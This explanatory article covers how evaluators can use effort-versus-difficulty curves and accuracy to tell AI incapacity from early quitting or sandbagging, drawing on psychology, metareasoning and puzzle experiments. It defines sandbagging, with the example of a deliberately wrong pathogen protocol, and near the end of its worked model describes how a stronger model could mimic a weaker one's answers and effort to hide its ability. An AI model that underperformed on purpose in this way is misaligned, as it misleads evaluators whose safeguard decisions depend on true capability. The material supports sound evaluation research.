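# Reading effort-versus-difficulty curves to tell real capability limits from withheld effort

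## What is an effort-versus-difficulty curve, and why would an evaluator read one?

An effort-versus-difficulty curve plots how much computation an AI model spends on test items against how hard those items are. The curve may help an evaluator who also has the model's scores work out why it failed certain items.

Suppose a model takes a test of 90 math problems: 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard. It solves 28 of the easy problems, 16 of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its written working, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), averages 5,000 on an easy problem and 30,000 on a medium one, but only 18,000 on a hard one.

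These numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real experiments. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 31,300 to 19,900. According to the paper, the simplest interpretation is that models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is hard. Other interpretations also fit these results.

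### Why a model fails an item

The model may lack the ability. Incapacity here means that the model would still fail with more effort and better elicitation. Elicitation is whatever an evaluator does to draw out a model's best performance, such as writing careful prompts, providing tools, allowing a larger budget, keeping the best of several attempts, or training the model further. A model that lacks the ability may also make a short attempt, because it has little to write once it has no useful ideas left.

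From the outside, early quitting looks the same as deliberate underperformance. The model stops when more work would still have raised its chance of success, but it isn't trying to look weak. A model trained to give brief answers might do this on exactly the problems that need long ones.

A model is sandbagging when it strategically scores below its capability on an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. A model that openly declines to explain how to culture a pathogen is refusing, whereas one that gives a deliberately wrong protocol so that the examiner will think it ignorant is sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the model need not have come up with the idea itself. A malicious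 developer can train a model to underperform covertly, and careless training can do so by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only hides it.

Finally, the limit may come from outside the model. An evaluator usually sets a token budget, the most tokens the model may spend on an item, and attempts at hard items reach it first. Faults in the computing service can have a similar effect. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, found that infrastructure faults alone sometimes left long attempts at hard problems truncated or empty. These failures affected 2.3% of GPT 5.4's attempts at its highest thinking level and pulled its raw average below its average at the next level down. The highest level had the higher average once the scoring treated those answers as missing instead of wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates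 AI models, checks after its test runs whether the model had enough tokens.

A safety decision can depend on which explanation is true, because developers tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) maps capability thresholds to protections. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also accepts that an early safety argument about sabotage by an AI system may rely heavily on the system's limited capabilities.

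Suppose the hard third of the test consists of weapons-related problems. If the model can't solve them, its failure is evidence for lighter safeguards. If it quit early or ran out of tokens, anyone with a bigger budget or a more insistent prompt may get the capability that the evaluator missed. The gap can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the model was sandbagging, the score sets no upper bound on its ability, and the evaluator has reason to distrust its other scores too. But an evaluator who treats every failure as concealment will burden harmless models with safeguards they don't need.

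### Tokens, traces and effort settings

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampling procedure uses the scores to pick the next token, the program appends that token to the list, and the cycle repeats. Each new token requires another round of computation, so researchers use token counts to measure effort.

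A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out extended working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens. Some companies show users the trace, while others hide it and report only its length on the bill.

Many models now have an effort setting, typically ranging from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", which changes how much computation the model uses without changing the model itself. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting on eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. For an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, the setting changed the length of the whole job as well as the amount of thinking within each step. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, raising the effort increased the average number of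 model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. A measure of an agent's effort therefore has to include steps, tool calls and attempts.

An effort setting differs from a token budget, which is a ceiling and makes no difference to a model that finishes early. Sun and colleagues found that the setting behaves more like a fixed multiplier on token use, so a model on a high setting uses many tokens even on tasks it had solved with few on a low one. A higher setting also doesn't always add successes. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at "high" and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance may account for some of the losses.

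### Plotting the two curves

The effort curve plots one model's effort against item difficulty under stated conditions. The accuracy curve plots the share of items the model solved against the same difficulty scale. To draw them, an evaluator fixes the prompt, the tools, the effort setting and the token budget, runs the model on each item (preferably several times), and groups items of similar difficulty. For each group, the mean number of tokens gives a point on the effort curve, and the proportion of correct answers gives a point on the accuracy curve.

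Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) published the best-known pair of graphs of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, took 25 samples per model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and placed the accuracy graphs above the graphs of thinking tokens. Token use rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed.

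The shape of the curve depends partly on whether the evaluator averages over all attempts or only failed ones. In the mathematics experiments described above, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average across all attempts declined gently, from 62,800 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest. Among failed attempts alone, it fell from 79,100 to 54,800. The all-attempts average was lower at the easiest level because the successful attempts there were short. An evaluator who wants to know how long a model keeps working on problems it fails to solve needs to plot failed attempts separately and mark truncated runs.

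### Grading difficulty

The horizontal axis needs a scale fixed without reference to how hard the tested model worked.

Puzzle size is the cleanest measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. But sizes aren't comparable across puzzles. Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap places along a line, needs only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so a puzzle of size 8 takes 80 moves in Checker Jumping and 255 in the Tower of Hanoi. Even puzzles that take the same number of moves can differ in difficulty, because a long solution can be a simple rule repeated many times.

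For realistic work, evaluators can measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses this measure. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against that human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

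The time people take on a task is a noisy measure of its difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed the task and a researcher has to guess, the factor is four. Tasks that take people equally long also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

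A more direct approach is to grade an item by how many other models fail it. The plain failure rate is easy to compute, but it depends on which models happen to be in the sample, and a figure from a weak group is not comparable with one from a strong group. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around human examinations, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted such models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They used the two-parameter logistic formula:

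P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the probability that the test-taker gets the item right, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, P is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply P changes around that point.

For a model with ability θ = 1 and two items with discrimination a = 1.5, the formula gives σ(1.5), or about 82%, on the item with difficulty b = 0 and σ(−1.5), or about 18%, on the item with b = 2. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%, and the items would be much less useful for telling stronger test-takers from weaker ones. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of b and the logarithm of the model's time horizon in place of θ, but its steepness is a property of the model rather than the item. The formula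 also underlies person-fit, a statistic that measures how improbable a pattern of right and wrong answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability.

An evaluator judging one model's effort shouldn't use that model's token use to measure difficulty, even though the two nearly match on average. Patel and colleagues found that token use, averaged over all the models in their study, rose steadily with item difficulty. For a single model, though, the method is circular. If the items on which the model spends most are treated as the hardest, its effort curve must rise, whatever the model did. A problem that the model dropped after a few hundred tokens would count as easy, so the graph would not show the drop in effort that the evaluator is looking for.

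How many tokens a model uses on a question also depends on things other than difficulty. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models faced several questions at once under a shared budget. With 20 questions, token use correlated only weakly with a question's difficulty (+0.11) and more strongly with its position in the exam (−0.48), with later questions getting fewer tokens.

If the tested model was among those used to calibrate the items, its own failures helped set their difficulty. Patel and colleagues checked for this by removing each model configuration in turn and refitting the scale, and no ability estimate moved by more than 0.063 on a leaderboard about three units long. That is reassuring, but the same model at its other thinking levels stayed in the calibration, and a strict evaluator would remove those too. Refitting also would not reveal a habit that all the models share. For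 example, if every model stops early on long problems, those problems will look harder than they are.

### One score and two unknowns

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has the capability to do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify the model with its core function and treat everything else, such as the sampling procedure and any added instructions, as background conditions of the test. By the same logic, an effort setting is a background condition, so turning it down does not change the capability.

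A model's estimated ability can change even when only its thinking level does. Patel and colleagues treated each thinking level of a model as a separate test-taker, and GPT 5.4's estimated ability rose by 0.62 between "low" and "high". In the formula above, with a = 1, that gain raises the chance of success on a borderline item from 50% to 65%. In item response theory, "ability" therefore means what a test-taker displayed at the effort it gave, so a strong model making little effort can receive the same θ as a weaker one making full effort.

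If a model can solve a hard problem only by working it through to the end, its success rate is the chance that it does so multiplied by its chance of success when it does. A model that always works to the end and succeeds a fifth of the time scores 20%. A model that works to the end on a quarter of the problems and solves four-fifths of those also scores 20%. The second model is four times as capable as the first on any problem it can be brought to finish, but an evaluator can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

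## In theory, can the shape of the curve separate inability from unwillingness?

The shape of the curve can only partly separate inability from unwillingness. The two models that both scored 20% differed in how often they worked a problem through to the end, so a record of their effort would help an evaluator tell them apart. But an agent's effort can drop on the hardest items either because it can't solve them or because it would gain too little by solving them.

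Unwillingness here means quitting early because more work isn't worthwhile under the agent's own objective. For a language model, that objective is whatever its training instilled. Psychologists and computer scientists have both built theories of when an agent should stop trying, and we can use these theories to work out fairly precisely what a curve can reveal.

### Limits that effort can and can't lift

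Norman and Bobrow (1975) drew the basic distinction in *On data-limited and resource-limited processes*. They treated performance on a task as a function of the mental resources, such as attention, that a person puts into it. Performance is resource-limited when more resources would improve it, and data-limited when they would make no difference because the information is too poor for further processing to help. The information may be poor in the stimulus, as when someone strains to hear a faint tone in loud noise, or in memory, as when someone tries to recall a word they never properly learned.

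Many tasks are resource-limited up to a point and data-limited after it. A person reading a smudged letter gains from looking harder until they have made out everything still legible. For a language model, a long multiplication is resource-limited as long as there are digits left to work through. A question about an obscure official's middle name is data-limited almost from the first token if the name never appeared in the training data. A data-limited failure suggests incapacity but doesn't establish it, since a search tool or further training might supply the missing information.

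The distinction between inability and unwillingness depends on how success on the same items changes with effort. An effort curve doesn't show this, because each point comes from a different group of items, attempted at whatever effort the model happened to give them.

It also matters who decides how much effort to give. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, which drew on *On data-limited and resource-limited processes* among other works, compared a person performing several tasks to a manufacturer making several products, and analysed the comparison using microeconomics. A manufacturer stops adding labour when the extra output no longer pays for it, so low output can reflect either a poor factory or a low price for the product.

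### Why effort rises and then drops

Brehm and Self (1989), in *The Intensity of Motivation*, developed a similar idea into a theory of how hard people try. They assumed that organisms conserve energy, so people put in only about as much effort as a task requires. An easy task gets little effort even when the prize is large. Effort then rises with difficulty until the task either exceeds the person's ability, as jumping 20 feet into the air would, or demands more effort than the goal is worth. Past either limit, effort drops to a low level. Brehm and Self called the most effort that a goal can justify "potential motivation", and modelled it as the product of the person's need, the value of the outcome, and the perceived chance that success will bring that outcome.

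Several experiments in the review found that effort rose with difficulty, then dropped when the task seemed impossible or nearly so. In one, participants could win a pen by memorising 2, 6 or 20 nonsense trigrams (three-letter strings) in two minutes, and the experimenters told the group given 20 that most people found this impossible. Systolic blood pressure, a common proxy for effort, rose most in the group given six. The experiment found no effect on heart rate or diastolic pressure. In another, participants avoided an electric shock by releasing a key quickly enough after a tone. Heart rate and systolic pressure rose more among people who had to keep improving their speed than among people given an easy time limit or a nearly impossible one. Participants met the easy limit on 671 of 680 trials and the nearly impossible one on 30 of 646.

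A study by Biner tested the other limit. Participants prepared to memorise 3, 8 or 45 trigrams, some for a dollar and others for a record album, which they valued more. Those offered the dollar rated it as more attractive when facing 8 trigrams than when facing 3 or 45. Those offered the record rated it higher at 8 than at 3, and the rating stayed high at 45. Both groups faced the same 45-trigram task, so the dollar group's ratings can't have dropped because the task was beyond them. The evidence is indirect, though, because Biner measured how attractive people found the prize, which Brehm and Self took as a sign of how much energy people were mobilising. A later review of the theory, *The Intensity Side of Volition*, relies on cardiovascular responses and handgrip force.

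Researchers in this literature faced the same problem of interpretation that evaluators face with AI models. Kukla gave people arithmetic problems and told some that the task was easy and others that it was moderately difficult. People with a strong drive to achieve performed better when they believed the task was difficult, and people with a weak drive performed better when they believed it was easy. Kukla proposed that the people with a weak drive thought themselves less able and saw the "difficult" task as hopeless. Brehm and Self pointed out that a difference in motivation would produce the same results.

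The problems in Kukla's study were identical under both descriptions, so effort followed perceived difficulty. An agent will abandon a problem it could have solved if it believes the problem is hopeless. It can also work hard on a problem it cannot solve. Brehm and Self predicted that people who know nothing about a task's difficulty will mobilise all the effort that the goal justifies, and they cited an experiment in which the ratings fit that prediction. If models behave similarly, they should reduce effort only on items that look impossible, and they should make a long attempt at an impossible item that looks ordinary.

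Scoring rules can also change the difficulty at which effort drops. In a goal-setting experiment with a demanding target, people paid for each piece of work did much better than people who earned a bonus only if they reached the target. All-or-nothing pay makes it reasonable not to try when the target seems out of reach. Most capability tests are also all-or-nothing, since they score each item as right or wrong.

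### The value of one more step

Computer scientists reached a similar stopping rule by asking how a program should divide its time between thinking and acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the best-known version, published in full in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the value of a computation as

VOC(c, B) = E[ maxₓ E(U(x) | B′) − maxₓ E(U(x) | B) ] − cost(c)

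Here c is a possible computation, B is what the agent believes now, B′ is what it will believe after the computation, and U(x) is the utility of taking action x, such as submitting a particular answer. The expression takes the value of the best action after thinking, subtracts the value of the best action now, averages the difference over the possible results of c, and deducts the cost of c. The agent carries out whichever computation has the highest value. Once no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

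Suppose a model assigns answer X a 60% chance of being right and answer Y a 40% chance, a correct answer earns 10 points, and each check deducts 1 point. A check that reveals the right answer raises the chance of answering correctly from 60% to 100%, which adds 4 points on average, or 3 after the deduction. A weaker check that could only move X to 52% or 68% would leave X as the better answer either way, so it would lose 1 point even though it changed the model's probabilities.

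An agent that follows this rule can perform well with little effort. Russell tested the rule on the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). The program kept examining positions only while the expected benefit outweighed the effort. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

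The rule can also make an agent quit too soon, because the formula above covers only the next computation. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also includes the benefits and costs of the computations that would follow. These matter because it often takes more than one computation to change an agent's decision, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations*.

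In a simple example built on their framework, an agent has to choose between a known option that succeeds 70% of the time and an untried one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely. The agent can simulate the untried option before choosing. One simulated success raises its estimated success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 70%, so an agent that looks only one step ahead runs no simulations. Two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4 and change the choice. If each simulation reduces the agent's reward by less than a hundredth of the reward for a success, the agent should run the first one.

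Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step agent continues, the optimal agent would too, so the one-step agent can stop too early but not too late. A short-sighted agent could likewise quit early on a mathematics problem it is able to solve, if the problem needs two lemmas that are each useless without the other.

Training can penalize a language model for long reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded each chain of reasoning for how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, and subtracted a fixed amount, γ, for every token. With γ set at 0.1, ten extra tokens increase the reward only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by more than about 2.7. The researchers sampled four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, and trained the model on them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then averaged 146 tokens per question and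 a rescaled accuracy of 63.5%. Training the same model with STaR, a method that selects chains only for correctness, gave 215 tokens and 61.9%. The penalty therefore reduced effort without hurting accuracy. A much larger penalty would presumably make the model quit early on long problems.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, applies a one-step version of the rule to people and reasoning models:

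mVOC(sₜ) = E[ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ ] − κ

V(sₜ) is the expected utility of stopping after t units of work with the best answer found so far, and κ is the utility lost by doing one more unit. Wang points out that difficulty affects this quantity only through what it implies about the next step. A hard problem may offer a promising approach, so it can be reasonable to decide differently on two equally hard problems. Two agents may also expect the same gain in accuracy but value it differently. If training happened to reward features of long answers for their own sake, a model might keep writing after the work had stopped helping.

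Wang's data suggest that models often keep going without success. On a set of 400 visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. Across six open-weight reasoning models, failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones, and at equal length the failed traces contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "actually". Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data can't show how a single model's effort varies over repeated attempts. Still, they give reason not to treat a long failure as proof that a model has reached its limit, because much of the extra text may have contributed little to solving the puzzle.

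### A worked model

These ideas fit into a small model. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent chooses the effort e that maximises

Vq(1 − exp(−ae/d)) − ke

V is the value of success and k is the value lost per unit of effort. The rest of the first term, q(1 − exp(−ae/d)), is the probability of success. It rises from zero towards a ceiling, q, as effort, e, grows, and it rises faster when the agent's ability, a, is high relative to the item's difficulty, d. A ceiling below 1 represents a data limit. Unwillingness appears as a low V/k, which is the value of success measured in units of effort.

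One more unit of effort adds Vq(a/d)exp(−ae/d) to the expected value and costs k. The agent should stop when the two are equal. Solving for e gives

e* = (d/a) ln(aqV/(kd))

as long as d is below aqV/k. On anything harder, the agent makes no effort at all. The factor d/a rises with difficulty because a harder item takes more work for the same chance of success. The logarithm falls because each unit of work buys less. The rise dominates at first, then the fall, so effort peaks at d = aqV/(2.718k) and declines to zero. At the peak the agent still succeeds at 63% of its ceiling rate. A decline in effort can therefore begin well before accuracy has collapsed.

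Putting e* back into the probability of success gives an accuracy of q − kd/(aV), or 1 − kd/(aV) when q = 1. Ability and value now appear only as a product, so an agent with half the ability and twice the V/k has exactly the same accuracy curve. Take a faster agent with a = 1 and V/k = 100, and a slower one with a = 0.5 and V/k = 200:

| Difficulty | Accuracy of both agents | Effort of the faster agent | Effort of the slower agent |
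|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 23 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 32 | 64 |
| 37 | 0.63 | 37 | 74 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 31 | 61 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 18 | 36 |

Scores would not separate these agents on any number of test items, but effort separates them immediately because the slower agent works twice as hard at every difficulty. If the faster agent also spent 64 units at d = 20, it would succeed 96% of the time. Measuring effort therefore tells us something about ability that we can't learn from accuracy alone.

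But the effort curve can't distinguish a low ceiling from a low value placed on success, because q and V/k appear in the formula for e* only as the product qV/k. An agent that can never solve more than half of the items has the same effort curve as one that could solve them all but values success half as much. To separate them, an evaluator also has to look at accuracy.

Even both measurements together can fail to separate inability from unwillingness. At d = 80, the faster agent from the table spends 17.9 units of effort and succeeds 20% of the time. This agent is uncapped, meaning its ceiling is 1 and enough effort would make success nearly certain. A capped agent with a = 5, q of about 0.30 and V/k of about 164 spends the same effort and has the same success rate at d = 80, but it runs out of useful ideas quickly and can't get past 30% however long it works.

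| At difficulty 80 | Uncapped agent | Capped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effort chosen | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Accuracy at that effort | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy with effort tripled | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy with the value of success doubled | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Changing the effort or the value of success distinguishes the two agents. Tripling the effort more than doubles the uncapped agent's accuracy but only brings the capped agent close to its ceiling. When the value of success doubles, the uncapped agent raises its effort to 73 units and the capped agent to only 29. In Norman and Bobrow's terms, the uncapped agent's performance was resource-limited and the capped agent's was mostly data-limited. Wang proposes this kind of experiment for reasoning models, with token budgets randomly assigned to repeated runs on the same item.

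If the ceiling and the other quantities stay constant, the rest of the curve can distinguish the capped agent from the uncapped one without the experiment. At d = 20, the uncapped agent spends 32 units of effort and succeeds 80% of the time, while the capped agent spends 10 and succeeds only 27% of the time. But a real model's ceiling probably falls as items get harder, because it has less relevant knowledge. Suppose the capped agent's V/k stays at 164 while its ceiling falls from about 0.88 at d = 20 to 0.30 at d = 80, and a, the speed at which it reaches the ceiling, rises from about 1.5 to 5. With suitable values at other difficulties, its effort and accuracy curves match the uncapped agent's at every difficulty. This is a plausible description of incapacity, because the agent has fewer useful ideas on harder items and gets through them sooner.

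### What the model takes for granted

The comparison between 32 and 64 units assumes that a unit of effort means the same thing for both agents. If the slower agent just used twice as many words for each step, its higher curve would give no information about its ability.

The agents also know each item's difficulty and their own ability. Kukla's participants judged difficulty less reliably, and a model that overestimates an item's difficulty would give up early even if it valued success highly.

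A less obvious assumption is that the agent commits to an amount of effort in advance and can't tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose instead that it recognises a correct solution when it finds one, as a programmer with a good set of tests might, and that its ceiling is 1. In this model its prospects never worsen while it works, so any item worth starting is worth finishing. With a = 1 and V/k = 100, the agent solves every item below d = 100, with average effort rising linearly with difficulty, and attempts nothing above it. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to zero at d = 100. Doubling the value of success would move this drop to d = 200, even though it looks like a hard limit on ability.

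Most importantly, the model assumes that the agent isn't imitating another agent. A much more capable agent could work out which items a weaker one would miss, answer those wrongly on purpose, and adjust the length of its working to match. Both of its curves would then be the same as the weaker agent's. More effort or higher stakes would expose it only if it failed to imitate how the weaker agent responds to those changes too. Whether real language models can keep up such an imitation needs to be tested by experiment.

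## Do reasoning models cut their effort when puzzles become too hard?

Several reasoning models cut their effort on the hardest puzzles in experiments from early 2025. As the puzzles grew, the models used more tokens up to roughly the size at which they stopped finding solutions, and fewer beyond it. The experiments gave the models no incentive to underperform, so the later dispute was about incapacity and early quitting rather than sandbagging.

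Newer models have replaced all those in these experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after a team at Apple reported their "complete accuracy collapse" on simple puzzles. We can therefore infer little about current systems from the puzzle sizes at which the 2025 models failed. The experiments still matter because critics examined them closely and found several ways an effort curve can mislead.

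### The Tents puzzle

Estermann and Wattenhofer, in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (March 2025), measured effort on Tents, a logic puzzle played on a grid. The player has to place a tent in a cell neighbouring each tree. No two tents may touch, even diagonally, and the number of tents in each row and column must match the figures at the edge of the grid. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle in time proportional to the number of cells, so the researchers expected token use to grow in proportion too.

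DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all received the same prompt, which asked for the completed grid without the use of code. No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells, and QwQ struggled above about 20. On the puzzles they solved, R1 and o3-mini used tokens roughly in proportion to puzzle size. Their token use rose at similar rates, but R1 used more tokens throughout. Gemini's token use could not be plotted because its number of thinking tokens was unknown.

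These lines leave out failed attempts, so they can't show what a model does when a puzzle is too hard for it. For o3-mini, Estermann and Wattenhofer also plotted token use on larger puzzles. Its token use peaked at around 100 cells and then declined, which they described as a possible "frustration" effect. The other models showed no such peak. No model solved a puzzle larger than 100 cells, so the declining part of the curve consists entirely of failures, and either incapacity or early quitting could have caused the decline.

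The researchers also varied o3-mini's effort setting. At higher settings, its token use rose more steeply with puzzle size. At "high", it solved puzzles of up to 10 by 10 cells, larger than it could solve at the lower settings, so some of its failures at the lower settings were due to limited reasoning effort. At "high", it also spent more tokens on small puzzles that it could already solve.

### Apple's four puzzles

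The Apple study appeared in June 2025, and *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues used two puzzles called River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

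The effort curves cover o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The researchers also compared R1 and Claude with versions that don't produce long reasoning. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

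Accuracy collapsed at very different solution lengths:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine.
- In Checker Jumping, the collapse came at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves.
- In River Crossing, it came at three actor-agent pairs, which takes 11 moves.
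- In Blocks World, R1 solved 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks and none with 30.

Shojaee and colleagues report in the published version of the paper that token use near the collapse fell most steeply in o3-mini and least steeply in Claude, and that most attempts ended well short of the 64,000-token limit. They took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far the models' reasoning can scale, since the models had tokens left to use.

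They also extracted every solution Claude proposed while thinking. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and went on to explore wrong ones, a form of overthinking. In one trace, it solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then went over the same solution six more times. On medium puzzles, the correct solutions came late in the trace. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, accuracy stayed near zero throughout the trace, so Claude's thinking brought it no closer to a solution.

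More attempts didn't help on the largest puzzles either. The models still failed when the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any one of several attempts succeeded, however much total computation the models received. This is some evidence of incapacity, because repeated attempts are a form of effort. But if every attempt stops early for the same reason, adding more attempts won't help.

### Puzzles with no solution

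The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. He credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, has since described the paper as a joke filled with errors rather than a genuine rebuttal. But its main objections are easy to check, and other critics made similar ones.

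One objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a three-person boat, at most five pairs can cross. Apple's paper described a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs, and scored every failure as zero. However, in the discussion below *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (Chan, 2025), a reader pointed out that the appendix to Apple's paper linked the three-person boat to puzzles of up to five pairs, so the team may have used a bigger boat for the rest.

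In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. The objection therefore applies only to the results for the largest puzzles, and the collapse still appears without them.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each combination of boat size and number of pairs, going up to 100 pairs. The model had little trouble with two-person and four-person boats, and reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs, which can take up to 200 moves. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that the five-pair puzzle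 has very few solutions, each of which needs precise planning.

The number of pairs was thus a poor measure of difficulty in River Crossing. Gemini's token use fell after five pairs even though it was solving the larger puzzles, so an evaluator who plotted tokens against the number of pairs might wrongly conclude that the model was giving up. When the puzzles are ranked by how often Gemini failed them, its effort does not drop on the hardest ones.

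### Answers too long to write out

Another objection concerned the length of the answers. The Apple team asked for every move of the Tower of Hanoi solution, all 2ᴺ − 1 of them for N disks. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write a move. At that rate, a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191).

The table shows how much of the budget a single complete list would use. The last column is an illustration that assumes a model makes errors at a constant rate and never corrects them. The rate, 0.67% per move, was chosen so that the result for eight disks matches R1's 18%.

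| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of 64,000-token budget | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | None, since the list doesn't fit |

The collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up no more than 4% of the token budget. The output limit explains the failures from 13 disks upwards (the first version of the Apple paper went up to 20), but not those at eight, nine or ten.

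The real limit was probably lower than 12 disks, because models need tokens for thinking as well as for the answer. Apple prompted them to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. Writing the list once while thinking and again in the answer would lower the limit to 11 disks. If a model also recorded the position of every disk after each move, at perhaps 50 tokens a move, ten disks would take about 61,000 tokens including the final list, and 11 wouldn't fit. Even under these assumptions, the limit is above the point of collapse.

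In an earlier version of the paper, Lawsen calculated a limit of six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse. The calculation assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the revised version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models stop because they misjudge how many tokens they can use.

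Shojaee and colleagues replied to the objection by dropping all the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointing to where the first wrong move occurred. It typically came at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Length limits can't have caused mistakes so early in the list.

But the early mistakes don't show that eight disks is a special threshold. At the constant error rate in the table, a model makes its first mistake after 150 moves on average, whatever the size of the puzzle. Accuracy still falls from 81% at five disks to 3% at nine, even though the model is no worse at choosing each move, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

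Under the same assumption, chance alone could produce a pattern that the Apple team found puzzling. Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks yet got past move 100 with ten, which the team took as evidence of inconsistent reasoning. At a constant error rate, about 28% of attempts would go wrong in the first 50 moves and about 51% would get past move 100, regardless of the number of disks.

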